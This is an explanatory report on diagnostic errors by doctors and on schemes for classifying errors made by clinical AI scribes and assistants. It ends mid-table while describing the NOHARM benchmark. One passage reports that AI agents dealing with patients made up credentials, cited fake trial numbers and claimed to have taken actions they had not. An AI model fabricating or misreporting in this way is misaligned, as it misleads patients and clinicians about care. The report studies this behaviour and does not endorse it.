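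Other researchers have found cognitive problems even more often, including in 92% of 209 emergency department cases. But such studies look back only at known errors. Doctors in clinics with inefficient processes also settle quickly on many diagnoses that turn out to be right. Without a comparison group of correct diagnoses, researchers cannot tell from these counts which factors made an error more likely.

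### Fast and slow thinking

Physician A knows what pneumonia is. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, has done much to popularise a psychological explanation of why such a doctor might still miss it. According to this account, people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when Physician A sees a cough and a mild fever in midwinter and recognises influenza almost at once. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and takes over when the doctor doesn't recognise a pattern and has to work through the possibilities. Medical students use System 2 for most patients and move towards System 1 as they gain experience.

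System 1 is usually right, but its errors tend to follow predictable patterns, which psychologists call cognitive biases. Graber and colleagues mention that Wikipedia lists more than 175 of them. Three come up often in writing about diagnosis.

Anchoring means holding on to an early or inherited diagnosis, giving weight to evidence that supports it and discounting evidence against it. If physician B reads "influenza" in A's note on day 3 and takes the higher fever as a sign that the influenza is getting worse, B has anchored on A's diagnosis.

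Premature closure happens earlier, when a doctor accepts the first diagnosis that explains most of the findings. Doctor A would make this error by deciding on influenza without asking what else causes a cough and a fever.

Search satisficing means stopping a search after finding something. The economist Herbert Simon coined "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. A radiologist who finds one nodule in a lung may stop looking and miss a second. Berbaum and colleagues produced this error experimentally by adding artificial nodules to chest images. Graber and colleagues treat search satisficing as another name for premature closure, although the radiologist's first finding was correct.

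Labels like these are harder to apply to real cases. Patient Safety Learning's *Diagnostic errors and delays* describes a woman whose surgeons suspected a tiny puncture of the bowel while removing her gallbladder but could not confirm it. Afterwards she had mild abdominal pain and nausea and did not want to eat. Staff attributed the tenderness to her incision and discharged her after three days. She collapsed 36 hours later with a perforated bowel and sepsis, and died two days after returning to hospital.

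A reviewer could call this anchoring on the normal pain of surgery, or premature closure because nobody followed up on the suspected puncture. The patient was also Jamaican and severely obese, so another reviewer might suspect affective bias, in which feelings about a patient distort a clinician's judgement. A reviewer might find some support for each explanation in the record, especially if they know that she died.

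### Can experts recognise a bias?

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested whether experts agree on such labels. They recruited 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who could be expected to know the common biases. Each physician read eight deliberately ambiguous cases and marked, on a list, the biases they thought the doctor in the case had shown. In half of the cases, the ending implied that the doctor's diagnosis was correct, and in the other half that it was wrong.

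The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis turned out to be right and 3.45 when it turned out to be wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis was wrong. Only the outcome had changed, so the doctor's reasoning did not account for the difference. This is hindsight bias. Once reviewers know that a diagnosis was wrong, an ordinary decision to stop testing looks like premature closure.

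The physicians also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases ranged from a kappa of 0.000 to 0.044, hardly better than chance. The two Swiss chart reviewers, who only had to decide whether an error had occurred, reached a kappa of 0.43.

The experiment was small and used deliberately ambiguous cases, so experts might agree more about obvious ones. It also does not show that doctors are free of biases. But it seriously weakens the findings from any study in which reviewers identified biases by reading cases they knew had gone wrong, including the finding that premature closure is the leading cause of error.

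Researchers can guard against hindsight bias by reading records in chronological order, as the Swiss reviewers did, or by comparing errors with correct diagnoses. In an earlier study, Zwaan's team reviewed the reasoning in the records of 247 patients with breathlessness at five Dutch hospitals, including patients whose doctors had made no error. They found signs of insufficient knowledge, but no evidence that biases had caused the errors.

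### Biases or missing knowledge?

That result belongs to a long-running dispute about what goes wrong in a doctor's reasoning. Researchers on Croskerry's side argue that doctors usually know enough but let intuition mislead them. Others argue that doctors err mainly because they don't know enough about the disease, including its less typical forms. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* describes the question as still open. *Clarifying the muddle*, a review of how medicine classifies biases, points out that position papers and expert guidelines still commonly name bias as a primary cause of error.

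The two accounts make different predictions. If most errors come from unchecked intuition, doctors who slow down should make fewer of them. The evidence for this is poor. When Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues timed doctors on written cases, correct diagnoses took less time than incorrect ones. Hard cases may simply take longer, but Jonathan Ilgen, Geoffrey Norman and their colleagues controlled the pace in experiments, telling some participants to be thorough and others to go as fast as they could, and found no difference in accuracy. In another experiment, however, very severe time pressure increased errors among novices.

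If errors come from missing knowledge, experience should reduce them. Senior trainees generally make fewer errors than junior ones, and doctors are more accurate on cases that resemble ones they have seen. In a study by Groves and colleagues, family physicians were worse than trainees at gathering and interpreting information but better at thinking of the right diagnosis, and they were more accurate overall. Their advantage seems to have come from quick recognition, which causes errors according to the bias account. But experience does not help indefinitely, since in most studies accuracy declines slightly with a doctor's age.

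Experiments have also shown that bias can affect doctors' diagnoses. Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues had doctors study a disease and later gave them cases that resembled it but had a different cause. The doctors tended to diagnose the disease they had studied. This is availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily. Because the researchers designed the cases to mislead, the results do not show how often the bias causes errors in a clinic. Two dermatology experiments found that a recent example can also improve accuracy when the next patient has the same disease.

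The strongest evidence for Croskerry's side is that reviewers of real errors rarely find a lack of knowledge (3% in Graber's study). But reviewers may be looking for gaps in textbook knowledge and overlooking gaps in experience. Physician A could pass any examination on pneumonia and still never have seen a patient whose pneumonia began with a mild fever and a cough. A reviewer would probably record premature closure, but a researcher on the other side would reply that A stopped too soon because A's experience gave no reason to continue.

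Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as knowledge. So far, the knowledge account has done better in experiments, though most of those used written cases, and bias labels have proved too unreliable to explain an individual error after the fact. The dispute matters in practice because one side would train doctors to notice biases and the other would give them more practice with particular diseases.

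### Failures around the doctor

The British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known account of how organisations contribute to accidents. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Reason distinguished between active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes by the people in direct contact with the patient. Latent conditions are weaknesses that managers and designers created earlier, and they may do no harm for years.

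Suppose physician A, running late, does not listen to the patient's chest but orders an X-ray to be safe. The X-ray shows pneumonia, but the report arrives after the patient has gone home. The clinic has not assigned anyone to phone patients with results, and its advice sheet on influenza does not say when to come back. A's omission of the chest exam is the active failure. The missing phone procedure and the poor advice sheet are latent conditions, and correcting either one might have saved the patient, whatever A did. If the clinic only reprimands A, both conditions will remain and could harm other patients.

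The model explains why blaming one person rarely makes an organisation safer. It is less helpful for deciding which weaknesses mattered, because every clinic has latent conditions and an investigator who knows the outcome can always find a few that seem to explain it.

Hardeep Singh and Dean Sittig, a specialist in medical computing, proposed a more detailed account for diagnosis in 2015, called the Safer Dx framework. (The chart-review instrument of the same name grew out of it.) The framework sets the diagnostic process inside a "sociotechnical" system, which means that people and technology affect each other and investigators should study them together. It has eight parts:

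- hardware and software
- the clinical content of that software
- the interface that staff use
- the people themselves
- workflow and communication
- the organisation's policies and culture
- outside rules and pressures
- the organisation's own measurement and monitoring

In the X-ray example, the software might send the report only to the doctor who ordered it. That works well until the clinic changes its rota and A is away the next day. Neither the software nor the rota is faulty on its own, so an investigator who checked them separately might find nothing wrong. Singh and Sittig also included feedback, so that an organisation uses what it learns from its errors to change the system that produced them.

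Schiff has since tried to connect the cognitive and system accounts by collecting "pitfalls", situations in which diagnosis repeatedly goes wrong in the same way. In *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls*, Schiff, Volodarskaya and colleagues (2022) searched thousands of incident reports, along with malpractice claims, case-conference reports and focus group responses. From 836 relevant cases, they identified 661 disease-specific pitfalls and 21 general ones. For example, doctors might repeatedly mistake early pneumonia for influenza during an epidemic. A clinic can warn its doctors about such a pitfall, or change its procedures, without first settling whether past errors came from bias, ignorance or haste.

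### Root cause analysis

Hospitals usually investigate a serious incident through root cause analysis, a structured search for the conditions that allowed it. The method came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and covers a range of techniques. Usually, the hospital appoints a small team that collects records, staff rotas and interviews, reconstructs what happened, asks why, and writes a report with recommendations. British hospitals have had 60 days to do this and American ones 45, according to *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017).

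Traditionally, hospitals used root cause analysis for system failures and sent questions about a doctor's judgement to peer review, where other doctors assess the individual's performance. Many diagnostic errors therefore never got one. The 2024 guide by Graber and colleagues adapts the method to include these errors, in five steps.

First, the hospital decides whether the case was a diagnostic error, using the Safer Dx instrument if in doubt. Graber and colleagues advise against long debates over this, since the hospital can learn from the case either way.

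The second step is to choose between root cause analysis and peer review. The guide recommends peer review only when a clinician was unfit to work, meant harm or was repeatedly reckless. To guard against hindsight bias, the hospital should base the choice on what the clinician did, not on how the patient fared.

Third, the hospital appoints a core team of four to six people. Unlike a traditional team, this one includes the clinicians involved in the case and someone who understands clinical reasoning. The patient or family may join the team, and it should at least interview them, because they often remember conversations that nobody wrote down.

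Fourth, the team looks for causes. Investigators normally begin within 72 hours, but for a diagnostic error the guide recommends starting immediately, because people soon forget what they were thinking and what else was going on. The interviewer asks physician A how certain the diagnosis seemed, whether anything else came to mind and how many patients were waiting. The team then uses the DEER steps to locate the failure and draws a "fishbone" diagram, with branches for the different groups of causes. For A's patient, the branches might look like this:

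| Branch | Possible contribution |
|---|---|
| The case | Early pneumonia closely resembled influenza |
| The patient | The patient did not mention being breathless |
| The context of care | A was an hour behind and tired |
| Clinical reasoning | A considered only influenza |

Fifth, the team recommends changes, at least one of them a high priority.

The diagram is an improvement on a simpler technique called the "five whys", in which investigators ask why something happened, then ask why about the answer, and so on until they reach a root cause. They might find that A missed the pneumonia because A did not listen to the chest, and that A did not listen because A was running late. Further questions would lead them to the appointment system, and they would not look at other causes. If the first answer had been that nobody ordered an X-ray, the same technique might have led to the price of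 X-rays. The World Health Organization and the English National Health Service both promote the five whys, but Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, points out that its popularity is not based on evidence that it works.

### Weak recommendations

Critics of root cause analysis focus on its recommendations. Safety specialists often grade these by how much they rely on people changing their behaviour. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* gives hospital examples of the grades. A strong recommendation might change an electronic form so that only a senior doctor can alter the criteria for calling emergency help. Reviewing how staff run their safety meetings is a medium-strength recommendation. Training is weak because it depends on staff remembering and applying it.

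By this standard, most investigations achieve little. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations*, collected 4,579 recommendations from ten studies of hospital investigations. Only 223 were strong, which is 4.9% of the total, or 6.8% excluding the many that did not fit the grading scheme. Just 16 introduced a physical or technical control that made the error difficult or impossible to repeat. None of the studies described a particular method for getting from causes to recommendations. However, most of the incidents were not diagnostic errors; they included falls, medication errors and surgery on the wrong part of the body.

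*Our first review*, an evaluation of investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, gives a typical example. A patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, partly because a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist had not communicated clearly. The investigators did not explain what had been unclear. They recommended describing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

Peerally and colleagues describe a case in which such measures failed. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation after an assistant brought a second lens into the room. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster about double-checking, and a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

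They give several reasons for results like this. Hospitals usually investigate themselves, using local staff who lack the training of professional accident investigators. A team with a deadline to meet and colleagues to protect may stop when it reaches a cause that everyone can accept. Some causes lie with equipment suppliers, whom the hospital cannot control. Hospitals also do not always carry out the recommended actions, and estimates of how often they do range from 45% to 70%. Finally, the name "root cause analysis" encourages people to look for a single cause, when an incident usually has many that interact.

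Defenders of the method question the grading. Graber and colleagues write that such rankings are "wisdom from the sages more than evidence-based conclusions". They argue that training may work better for diagnosis than for other safety problems, because doctors rarely receive formal teaching in clinical reasoning and tend to be overconfident. Hospitals can use connectors that prevent someone from attaching the wrong tube, but they can't install a device that forces a doctor to think of pneumonia.

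The defenders are right that the critics have mostly counted types of recommendation and not measured their effects. But Graber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the effects of the measures they suggest, either. They also expect more from specific exercises, such as practice in telling apart diseases with similar symptoms, than from general teaching about reasoning. Their argument offers little support for the posters and reminders that make up so many action plans.

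Neither side wants to abandon investigations. Peerally and colleagues still call root cause analysis promising, but they want professional investigators, analysis of many incidents together, and checks on whether the resulting changes worked. Pooling cases would also help with the problem in Graber's 100 cases, because a cause found alongside six others in one case may be incidental, but one that recurs across cases deserves attention.

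### Learning from correct diagnoses

All of these methods start with something that went wrong, whereas Safety-II, an approach from safety research outside medicine, starts with the much larger number of occasions when things go right. Its supporters, who call the traditional approach Safety-I, argue that people keep complex organisations safe by constantly adjusting to delays, missing information and other problems, and that an investigator who looks only at failures will not see how people make these adjustments.

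In diagnosis, this would mean studying how doctors at a busy clinic usually pick out the few patients with pneumonia from the many with influenza. Perhaps an experienced nurse warns them about anyone who looks unusually ill, or one doctor phones patients the next day if their diagnosis was uncertain. No incident report would mention either habit, and a manager trying to save time could easily end both.

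Graber and colleagues see practical advantages in this approach, since clinicians talk more willingly about successes than about errors and there are far more successes to learn from. They suggest pairing the investigation of a missed diagnosis with a review of a similar case in which someone made the diagnosis quickly. This allows a comparison that studying errors alone does not. For example, if A was an hour late in both cases, lateness is a less convincing explanation for the miss.

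They also expect Safety-II to avoid hindsight bias, at least when researchers follow cases forward. Reviews of past successes seem more vulnerable. In Zwaan's experiment, physicians reported about half as many biases when they knew the diagnosis was right, so a reviewer who studies a success may excuse a shortcut that would look careless after a failure. A hospital could reduce this problem by hiding how each case ended until reviewers had described what the doctor did, although any doctors they interviewed would still know the outcomes of their own cases.

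## How can AI errors in clinics be classified?

The DEER checklist shows at which step a doctor's diagnosis went wrong, but none of its seven steps covers an AI scribe's draft or an AI assistant's list of suggestions. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several classifications specifically for AI errors. Some sort errors by where in the software they arose, and others by what is wrong with the text, how much harm it could do, or what kind of malfunction caused it. A hospital that files every faulty note under "AI error" cannot tell whether to change the software, its instructions, or the way doctors check its output.

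### What the schemes sort by

The simplest scheme, by Hose, Handley and colleagues (2025) in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, first separates errors in the system's input from errors in its output. A patient who types the wrong dose into a chatbot makes an input error, while a chatbot that gives the wrong dose makes an output error. The researchers then sort the errors by type and rate their clinical significance.

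They tried the scheme on chatbot answers to 27 patient queries and found 45 errors, of which 42% were omissions and a quarter were rated highly significant. In an AI scribe's notes from 11 simulated visits, they found 66 errors, of which 83% were omissions and none were rated highly significant. Both trials dealt with output errors, so they provide little evidence of how well the input half of the scheme works.

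*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) examines the text itself in more detail. It adapts an engineering method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, in which experts list the ways a product could fail before it does. The study's panel of eight listed 14 ways an AI-written discharge summary could fail. Reviewers score each failure from 1 to 5 for how often it occurs, how severe its effects would be and how hard it is to detect. Engineers often multiply such scores to decide what to fix first. A rare omission that nobody would notice but that could disable a patient might score 2 × 5 × 5 = 50, while a common spelling mistake might score 5 × 1 × 1 = 5.

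*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender et al., 2026) classifies errors in letters that explain to patients the decision of a molecular tumour board, a group of specialists who recommend cancer treatment based on genetic findings. The four types of error are factual mistakes, omissions, "noise" (unnecessary or misleading content) and poor language. Each error is also rated minor, major or critical, and a single critical error makes the whole letter unusable.

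Their results show why the types are worth separating. Seven oncologists reviewed 50 letters written by one model. For half of the letters, the researchers had added an expert's example to the model's instructions. Adding examples had improved most automatic measures of text quality. But the number of letters with a critical error rose from 5 of 25 to 10 of 25, though this increase was not statistically significant in so small a sample. The most common type of error also changed from language to factual. A hospital that relied on the automatic scores would have chosen the version in which the oncologists found more letters with critical errors.

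Some diagnostic systems look up documents before they answer, so errors can start at more steps. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built one with five actions: reasoning about possible diagnoses, looking up guidelines, matching the patient with similar past patients, searching the literature and giving a final diagnosis. They measured whether the matching step found a past patient with the right disease, and whether the right disease came up in the reasoning even when the final answer was different. Such measures could help show where a system's diagnosis went wrong, as DEER does for doctors' diagnoses. If the right disease never came up, the search probably failed. If it came up but the system chose another, the system weighed the evidence incorrectly. A hospital can sort errors this way only if the vendor lets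 it see the system's log.

Kato, Komura and colleagues (2025), in *Medicine for artificial intelligence*, treat all AI malfunctions, not only clinical ones, as diseases. Their manual, modelled on the one psychiatrists use, lists 45 "disorders" in nine chapters, with diagnostic criteria, treatments and prognosis. This approach has some merit, because a false answer caused by a poor search needs a different remedy from one caused by a misread question. But a hospital that has bought a chatbot usually can't examine its inner workings to confirm the cause of an error, the way a doctor can order a blood test for a suspected disease. Kato and colleagues also acknowledge that they drew up the list with the help of LLMs and without expert consensus, and that some entries do not clearly separate symptoms from diagnostic criteria.

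*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) presents the classification scheme closest to a hospital's own investigations. The scheme draws on the morbidity and mortality conference, where surgeons review deaths and complications without assigning blame. Reviewers give each incident four labels: the trigger that exposed a weakness, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care (the "clinical pathway") and the corrective action.

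One test case concerns methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week. A new patient's records did not include how often she took it, and her pill bottle was labeled for daily use. The AI recommended a refill with daily dosing, which can be fatal. The trigger was the incomplete record, and the mechanism was that the model accepted a wrong source. The effect on care was an unsafe recommendation, and the corrective actions included an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug.

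### Omissions and hallucinations

Most schemes for classifying errors in text distinguish omissions from "hallucinations", which usually means statements with no basis in the source. Omissions tend to be far more common, but each one is less likely to be serious. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight recorded consultations to seven commercial scribes and had four doctors rate the severity of every error from 1 to 5. In the table, errors with an average rating of 4 or more count as severe. The last two figures in the right-hand column can be calculated from the others.

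| Error type | Share of all errors | Share of that type rated severe | Share of all severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 83.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Factual inaccuracies | 8.3% | 17.6% | about 20% |
| Hallucinations | 7.8% | 18.8% | about 20% |

Hallucinations were more than three times as likely as omissions to be severe, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for most of the severe errors. A classification has to record both the type and the severity of each error to show this.

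A larger study shows a similar pattern when its errors are compared by count. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4, now an old model, had written from consultation transcripts. The doctors found 191 hallucinations and 1,712 omissions, or about nine omissions for each hallucination. The paper reports these as rates of 1.47% and 3.45%, which are not directly comparable because the first is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes and the second is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts.

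Asgari and colleagues call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They emphasise that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But there were far more omissions overall, so the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

Errors of commission can outnumber omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used both video and sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and 36 of those were errors of commission, such as a wrong date of birth or drug name. A hospital should not assume that a new tool will make the same kinds of error as the last one.

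### Why "hallucination" is too coarse

The word "hallucination" covers several kinds of false statement that need different remedies. The table shows four of them, using the case of the patient whose pneumonia physician A mistook for influenza. The remedies are examples.

| Kind | What the scribe's note says | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The lungs were clear, although A never listened to them | Leave the field blank unless A reported a finding |
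| Distortion | The patient is not breathless, although the patient said the opposite | Link each statement to that moment in the recording |
| Wrong attribution | The patient has asthma, although it is the patient's brother who does | Record whom each statement is about |
| Unsupported inference | Smoking is causing the cough, although A never said so | Allow the note to give a cause only if A named one |

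All four kinds, or close variants, appear in real outputs. Of the 191 hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 were errors of context and 20 were false claims about causes. The negations mostly contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. The researchers considered them the most worrying, because a later reader of the note cannot tell which version is true.

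AI assistants can also invent things that rarely come up in a scribe's work. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal directly with patients, found agents that made up a clinician's credentials, cited clinical trials with fake reference numbers, or claimed to have taken an action when they had not sent the command for it. Software can catch some of these by looking up the reference number or checking the log of commands. These checks would miss a real paper cited for a claim it does not support, so someone has to compare the claim with the paper.

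A group of hospitals in Taiwan chose its remedy according to the type of error. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a model that sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened its instructions and had nurses confirm every note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs, displaying the recorded values directly instead, but kept it for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable. Recording only that the model "hallucinated" would have given them no reason to treat the two tasks differently.

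Researchers have split hallucination in several other ways, with mixed success. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* proposes seven categories, including false medical facts, fabricated citations, faulty reasoning and "harmful or unsafe recommendations". The last of these describes a possible consequence rather than a kind of falsehood. An unsafe recommendation can come from an invented fact or from true facts badly combined, so two coders could reasonably put the same answer in different categories. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a safety filter for patient chatbots, scores factual and reasoning errors separately, then uses the higher score as its overall result. That result alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

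*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* explains a further distinction, between statements that contradict the source and statements that merely go beyond it. Some tools have to go beyond it. For example, a letter to a cancer patient should explain what a biomarker is, although the tumour board's report does not. Many schemes would count that explanation as a hallucination. Pakull and colleagues avoid this by recording whether an error concerns the patient's report or general medical knowledge, and checking each against the appropriate source.

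### One incident under three schemes

These schemes mostly judge one output at a time, but in a clinic one tool's output can become the next tool's input. In an invented example, a woman tells her doctor that her back pain has been getting worse for several days. She has a slight fever, and she mentions that another clinic gave her a spinal injection two weeks earlier. The AI scribe leaves the injection out of the note. The doctor then asks an AI assistant, which works from the note, for possible diagnoses. It lists muscle strain, a slipped disc and a kidney infection, but not a spinal abscess, a pocket of infection that can follow an injection and cause paralysis. The doctor accepts the list. Six days later the patient's legs are weak, and a scan shows an abscess.

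There is some evidence that scribes pass on errors in this way. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter had made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Of the interpreter's nine omissions, one scribe repeated six and the other seven.

The table shows how a reviewer might code the abscess case under DEER and two of the AI schemes.

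| Event | DEER | Hose and colleagues | Mui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe leaves out the injection | History, at most | Output error, omission | Trigger |
| Assistant does not list an abscess | No separate code | Output omission, or input error | Mechanism |
| Doctor accepts the list | Assessment | No code | Part of the clinical pathway |
| Diagnosis comes six days late | No code | High clinical significance | Clinical pathway |

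DEER does not record the software's role in an error. The doctor failed to consider an abscess, so a reviewer would probably choose the code "assessment". The reviewer would choose the same code if the doctor had written the note and thought of the three diagnoses without software. A hospital with 50 such cases could not tell from the codes how many involved an AI scribe.

The scheme of Hose and colleagues covers the software but leaves out the doctor and the connection between the two tools. The missing injection is an output error for the scribe and an input error for the assistant, so a reviewer could count one fault twice. Reviewers could also disagree about whether the assistant made an error of its own. Back pain with a fever might be reason enough to mention a spinal infection, even if the note doesn't mention the injection. If a reviewer decides that it isn't, the assistant did as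 well as anyone could with that note. But the doctor had heard about the injection, so there was still a missed opportunity under Singh's definition.

Mui and colleagues' approach preserves the most detail about the incident. They ask reviewers to follow the case from the patient to the software, the doctor and the outcome, and to avoid blaming only the machine or only the clinician. But their form for clinicians has a single entry for the AI tool, and their chain has only one mechanism. The scribe's omission is therefore the trigger if the hospital reviews the assistant, but the mechanism if it reviews the scribe. Two committees could classify this incident differently and recommend different corrective actions. A separate entry for each tool, with a link between them, would solve the problem.

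### The same error with different consequences

The abscess patient was unlucky that nothing else revealed the injection. If a nurse had asked about recent procedures, the same omission would have been a near miss. The harm an error does depends on the rest of the patient's care as well as on the error itself, and a study of bowel biopsies shows how much that care can matter.

In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes of IGUANA, an AI tool that sorts images of colon biopsies into normal and abnormal. Its developers intend it to report normal biopsies without a pathologist, so the dangerous error is to call an abnormal slide normal. It made this error on 220 of 5,054 slides, affecting 7.9% of the 2,080 patients.

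The researchers then asked what would have happened to these patients if the hospital had relied on the tool. They could answer the question fully for 129 of them, because IGUANA had assessed every colon biopsy from the same examination.

| Level of harm | Patients |
|---|---|
| None | 114 (88.4%) |
| Minimal | 10 |
| Minor | 3 |
| Moderate | 1 |
| Major | 1 |

When the tool missed an abnormality, the most common protection was that it had recognised the abnormality in another biopsy from the same patient. Almost as often, the missed finding was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed.

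Evans and colleagues repeated the exercise as if each slide had been the patient's only one. The share of missed slides that would have caused harm rose to 57%, compared with 15% (27 of 177) among the patients they could review in full. The software made the same type of error in both calculations, but the patient no longer had the protection of a second biopsy. A hospital that takes fewer biopsies could therefore see more harm from the same tool with the same error rate.

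The researchers conclude that the tool may be more suitable for use than its error rate implies. That is reasonable, but reviewers who knew the correct diagnosis estimated the harm, and one case of major harm is not negligible for a tool meant to work without a pathologist. A record of harm alone would also have hidden a pattern in the errors. IGUANA missed 11 polyps of an unusual kind that lacks the saw-toothed shape it relies on to recognise them, and none of these needed treatment. The most serious miss was a cancer that also looked unusual.

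### What a record needs

A usable record of an AI error therefore needs at least six fields. The table fills them in for the abscess case, with a column for each tool.

| Field | Scribe | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Recording the history | Listing possible diagnoses |
| Error type | Omission | Omission, after an incomplete note |
| Severity | Six-day delay, weakness in the legs | The same |
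| Detectability | Poor, because the note looked complete | Better, if the doctor recalled the injection |
| Who caught it | Nobody until the scan | Nobody until the scan |
| Model version | Scribe's version and settings | Assistant's version and settings |

**Severity** ratings need to state which scale they use, because published scales measure different things. The scale in the colon-biopsy study describes what would happen to the patient. *MedVAL* (2025), a method for checking medical text, grades an output by what staff should do with it, from using it without review to discarding it. Asgari and colleagues also consider how many people an error could affect, rating one death as "major" and several as "catastrophic". This makes sense for software, which can repeat a mistake for every patient until someone changes it. For a near miss, the record should describe the harm that could have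 followed and state that it did not occur.

**Detectability** and **who caught it** are related. A reader may spot an invented illness in a note, but only someone who was in the room or has the recording can find an omission. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the physicians who had seen the patients checked the draft notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed user comments about a scribe, including complaints about invented conditions and missing discussions of surgery. Such comments are useful, but they cover only errors that somebody noticed. If a hospital records who caught each error, it can see which safeguards work and which errors reach the patient's next doctor.

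**Model version** has no equivalent in the study of human error. Vendors update their products often, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce an output a month later. Recording the model's name is not enough, because its instructions and the surrounding software also affect the output. Asgari and colleagues kept the same version of GPT-4 but had it extract a list of facts from each transcript before writing the note. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Mui and colleagues therefore ask investigators to record the instructions and settings, and to preserve the input, the output and the logs. If the hospital can't obtain these, they treat the gap as a weakness to correct.

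### Do coders agree?

A record is only useful for comparison if two people would fill it in the same way. Evidence on this has been published for only a few of the schemes, and the results of the largest test are discouraging. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians checked the same 30 summaries of discharge letters and marked items they thought were wrong as missing, irrelevant or hallucinated. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.20 for both missing information and irrelevant details and 0.24 for hallucinations, about half what the two Swiss chart reviewers had reached.

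The study also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for whether the content was right or wrong. This statistic measures how consistently ratings separate good items from bad ones, and 0.91 is usually considered excellent. Deschepper attributes the gap between the two kinds of measure partly to skewed answers, since most items were correct. Averaging is another likely reason. If one clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.24, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of 31 clinicians:

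31 × 0.24 ÷ (1 + 30 × 0.24) = 7.44 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 0.91

That matches the reported figure. So a panel of 31 can be reliable even if its individual members are not, but a hospital will normally have only one or two people to code an incident.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear categories. In one letter, vitamin D was listed among the medicines on admission but not at discharge, and the model described it as "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination and others did not. It could also count as an unsupported inference, but the form did not offer that label. Adding categories does not help if they overlap. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to sort errors in an Italian hospital into seven categories, including factual errors, hallucinations and contradictions of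 the source. A dose copied wrongly from the source seems to fit at least two of them.

Training and revision can improve agreement between reviewers. Bednarczyk and colleagues tested their scheme on 36 summaries over two rounds, and reviewers agreed more in the second. Agreement reached "moderate-to-substantial" levels for identifying the type of failure and "good" levels for severity and detectability. The summaries covered only four patients, so the reviewers may have become familiar with the cases as well as the scheme.

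Mui and colleagues report perfect agreement, 20 out of 20, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds because two authors coded five cases that the team had prepared to illustrate the scheme. The labels are also whole phrases rather than choices from a fixed list, so it is hard to say what would have counted as disagreement. Kato and colleagues have not yet measured agreement on their 45 disorders and say they need to.

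Among less artificial tasks, agreement was highest in the study of interpreter errors, where coders agreed on 39 of 40 judgements. Their task was much narrower, because they only had to decide whether a known error appeared in the note. Hospitals could also give coders narrow questions, asking first whether a statement is in the recording, then whether it contradicts the recording, and only then how to classify it.

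## How often do medical AI assistants err?

Published error rates for medical AI assistants range from about 2% to more than 80%. Researchers set the models different tasks and counted different things as errors. Most used written cases, so they measured the quality of the advice rather than what happened to patients who followed it.

### NOHARM

At Stanford, a primary care doctor who is unsure about a patient can write to a specialist, who reads the record and replies. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI models on 100 of these consultations from ten specialties, with identifying details altered. The models answered in the specialist's place. The first version, from December 2025, covered 31 models. A 2026 revision includes newer models and a larger comparison with doctors.

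To score the answers, the team listed what a doctor might do in each case, such as order a test, start a drug or refer the patient. The lists contain 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out (omission) |
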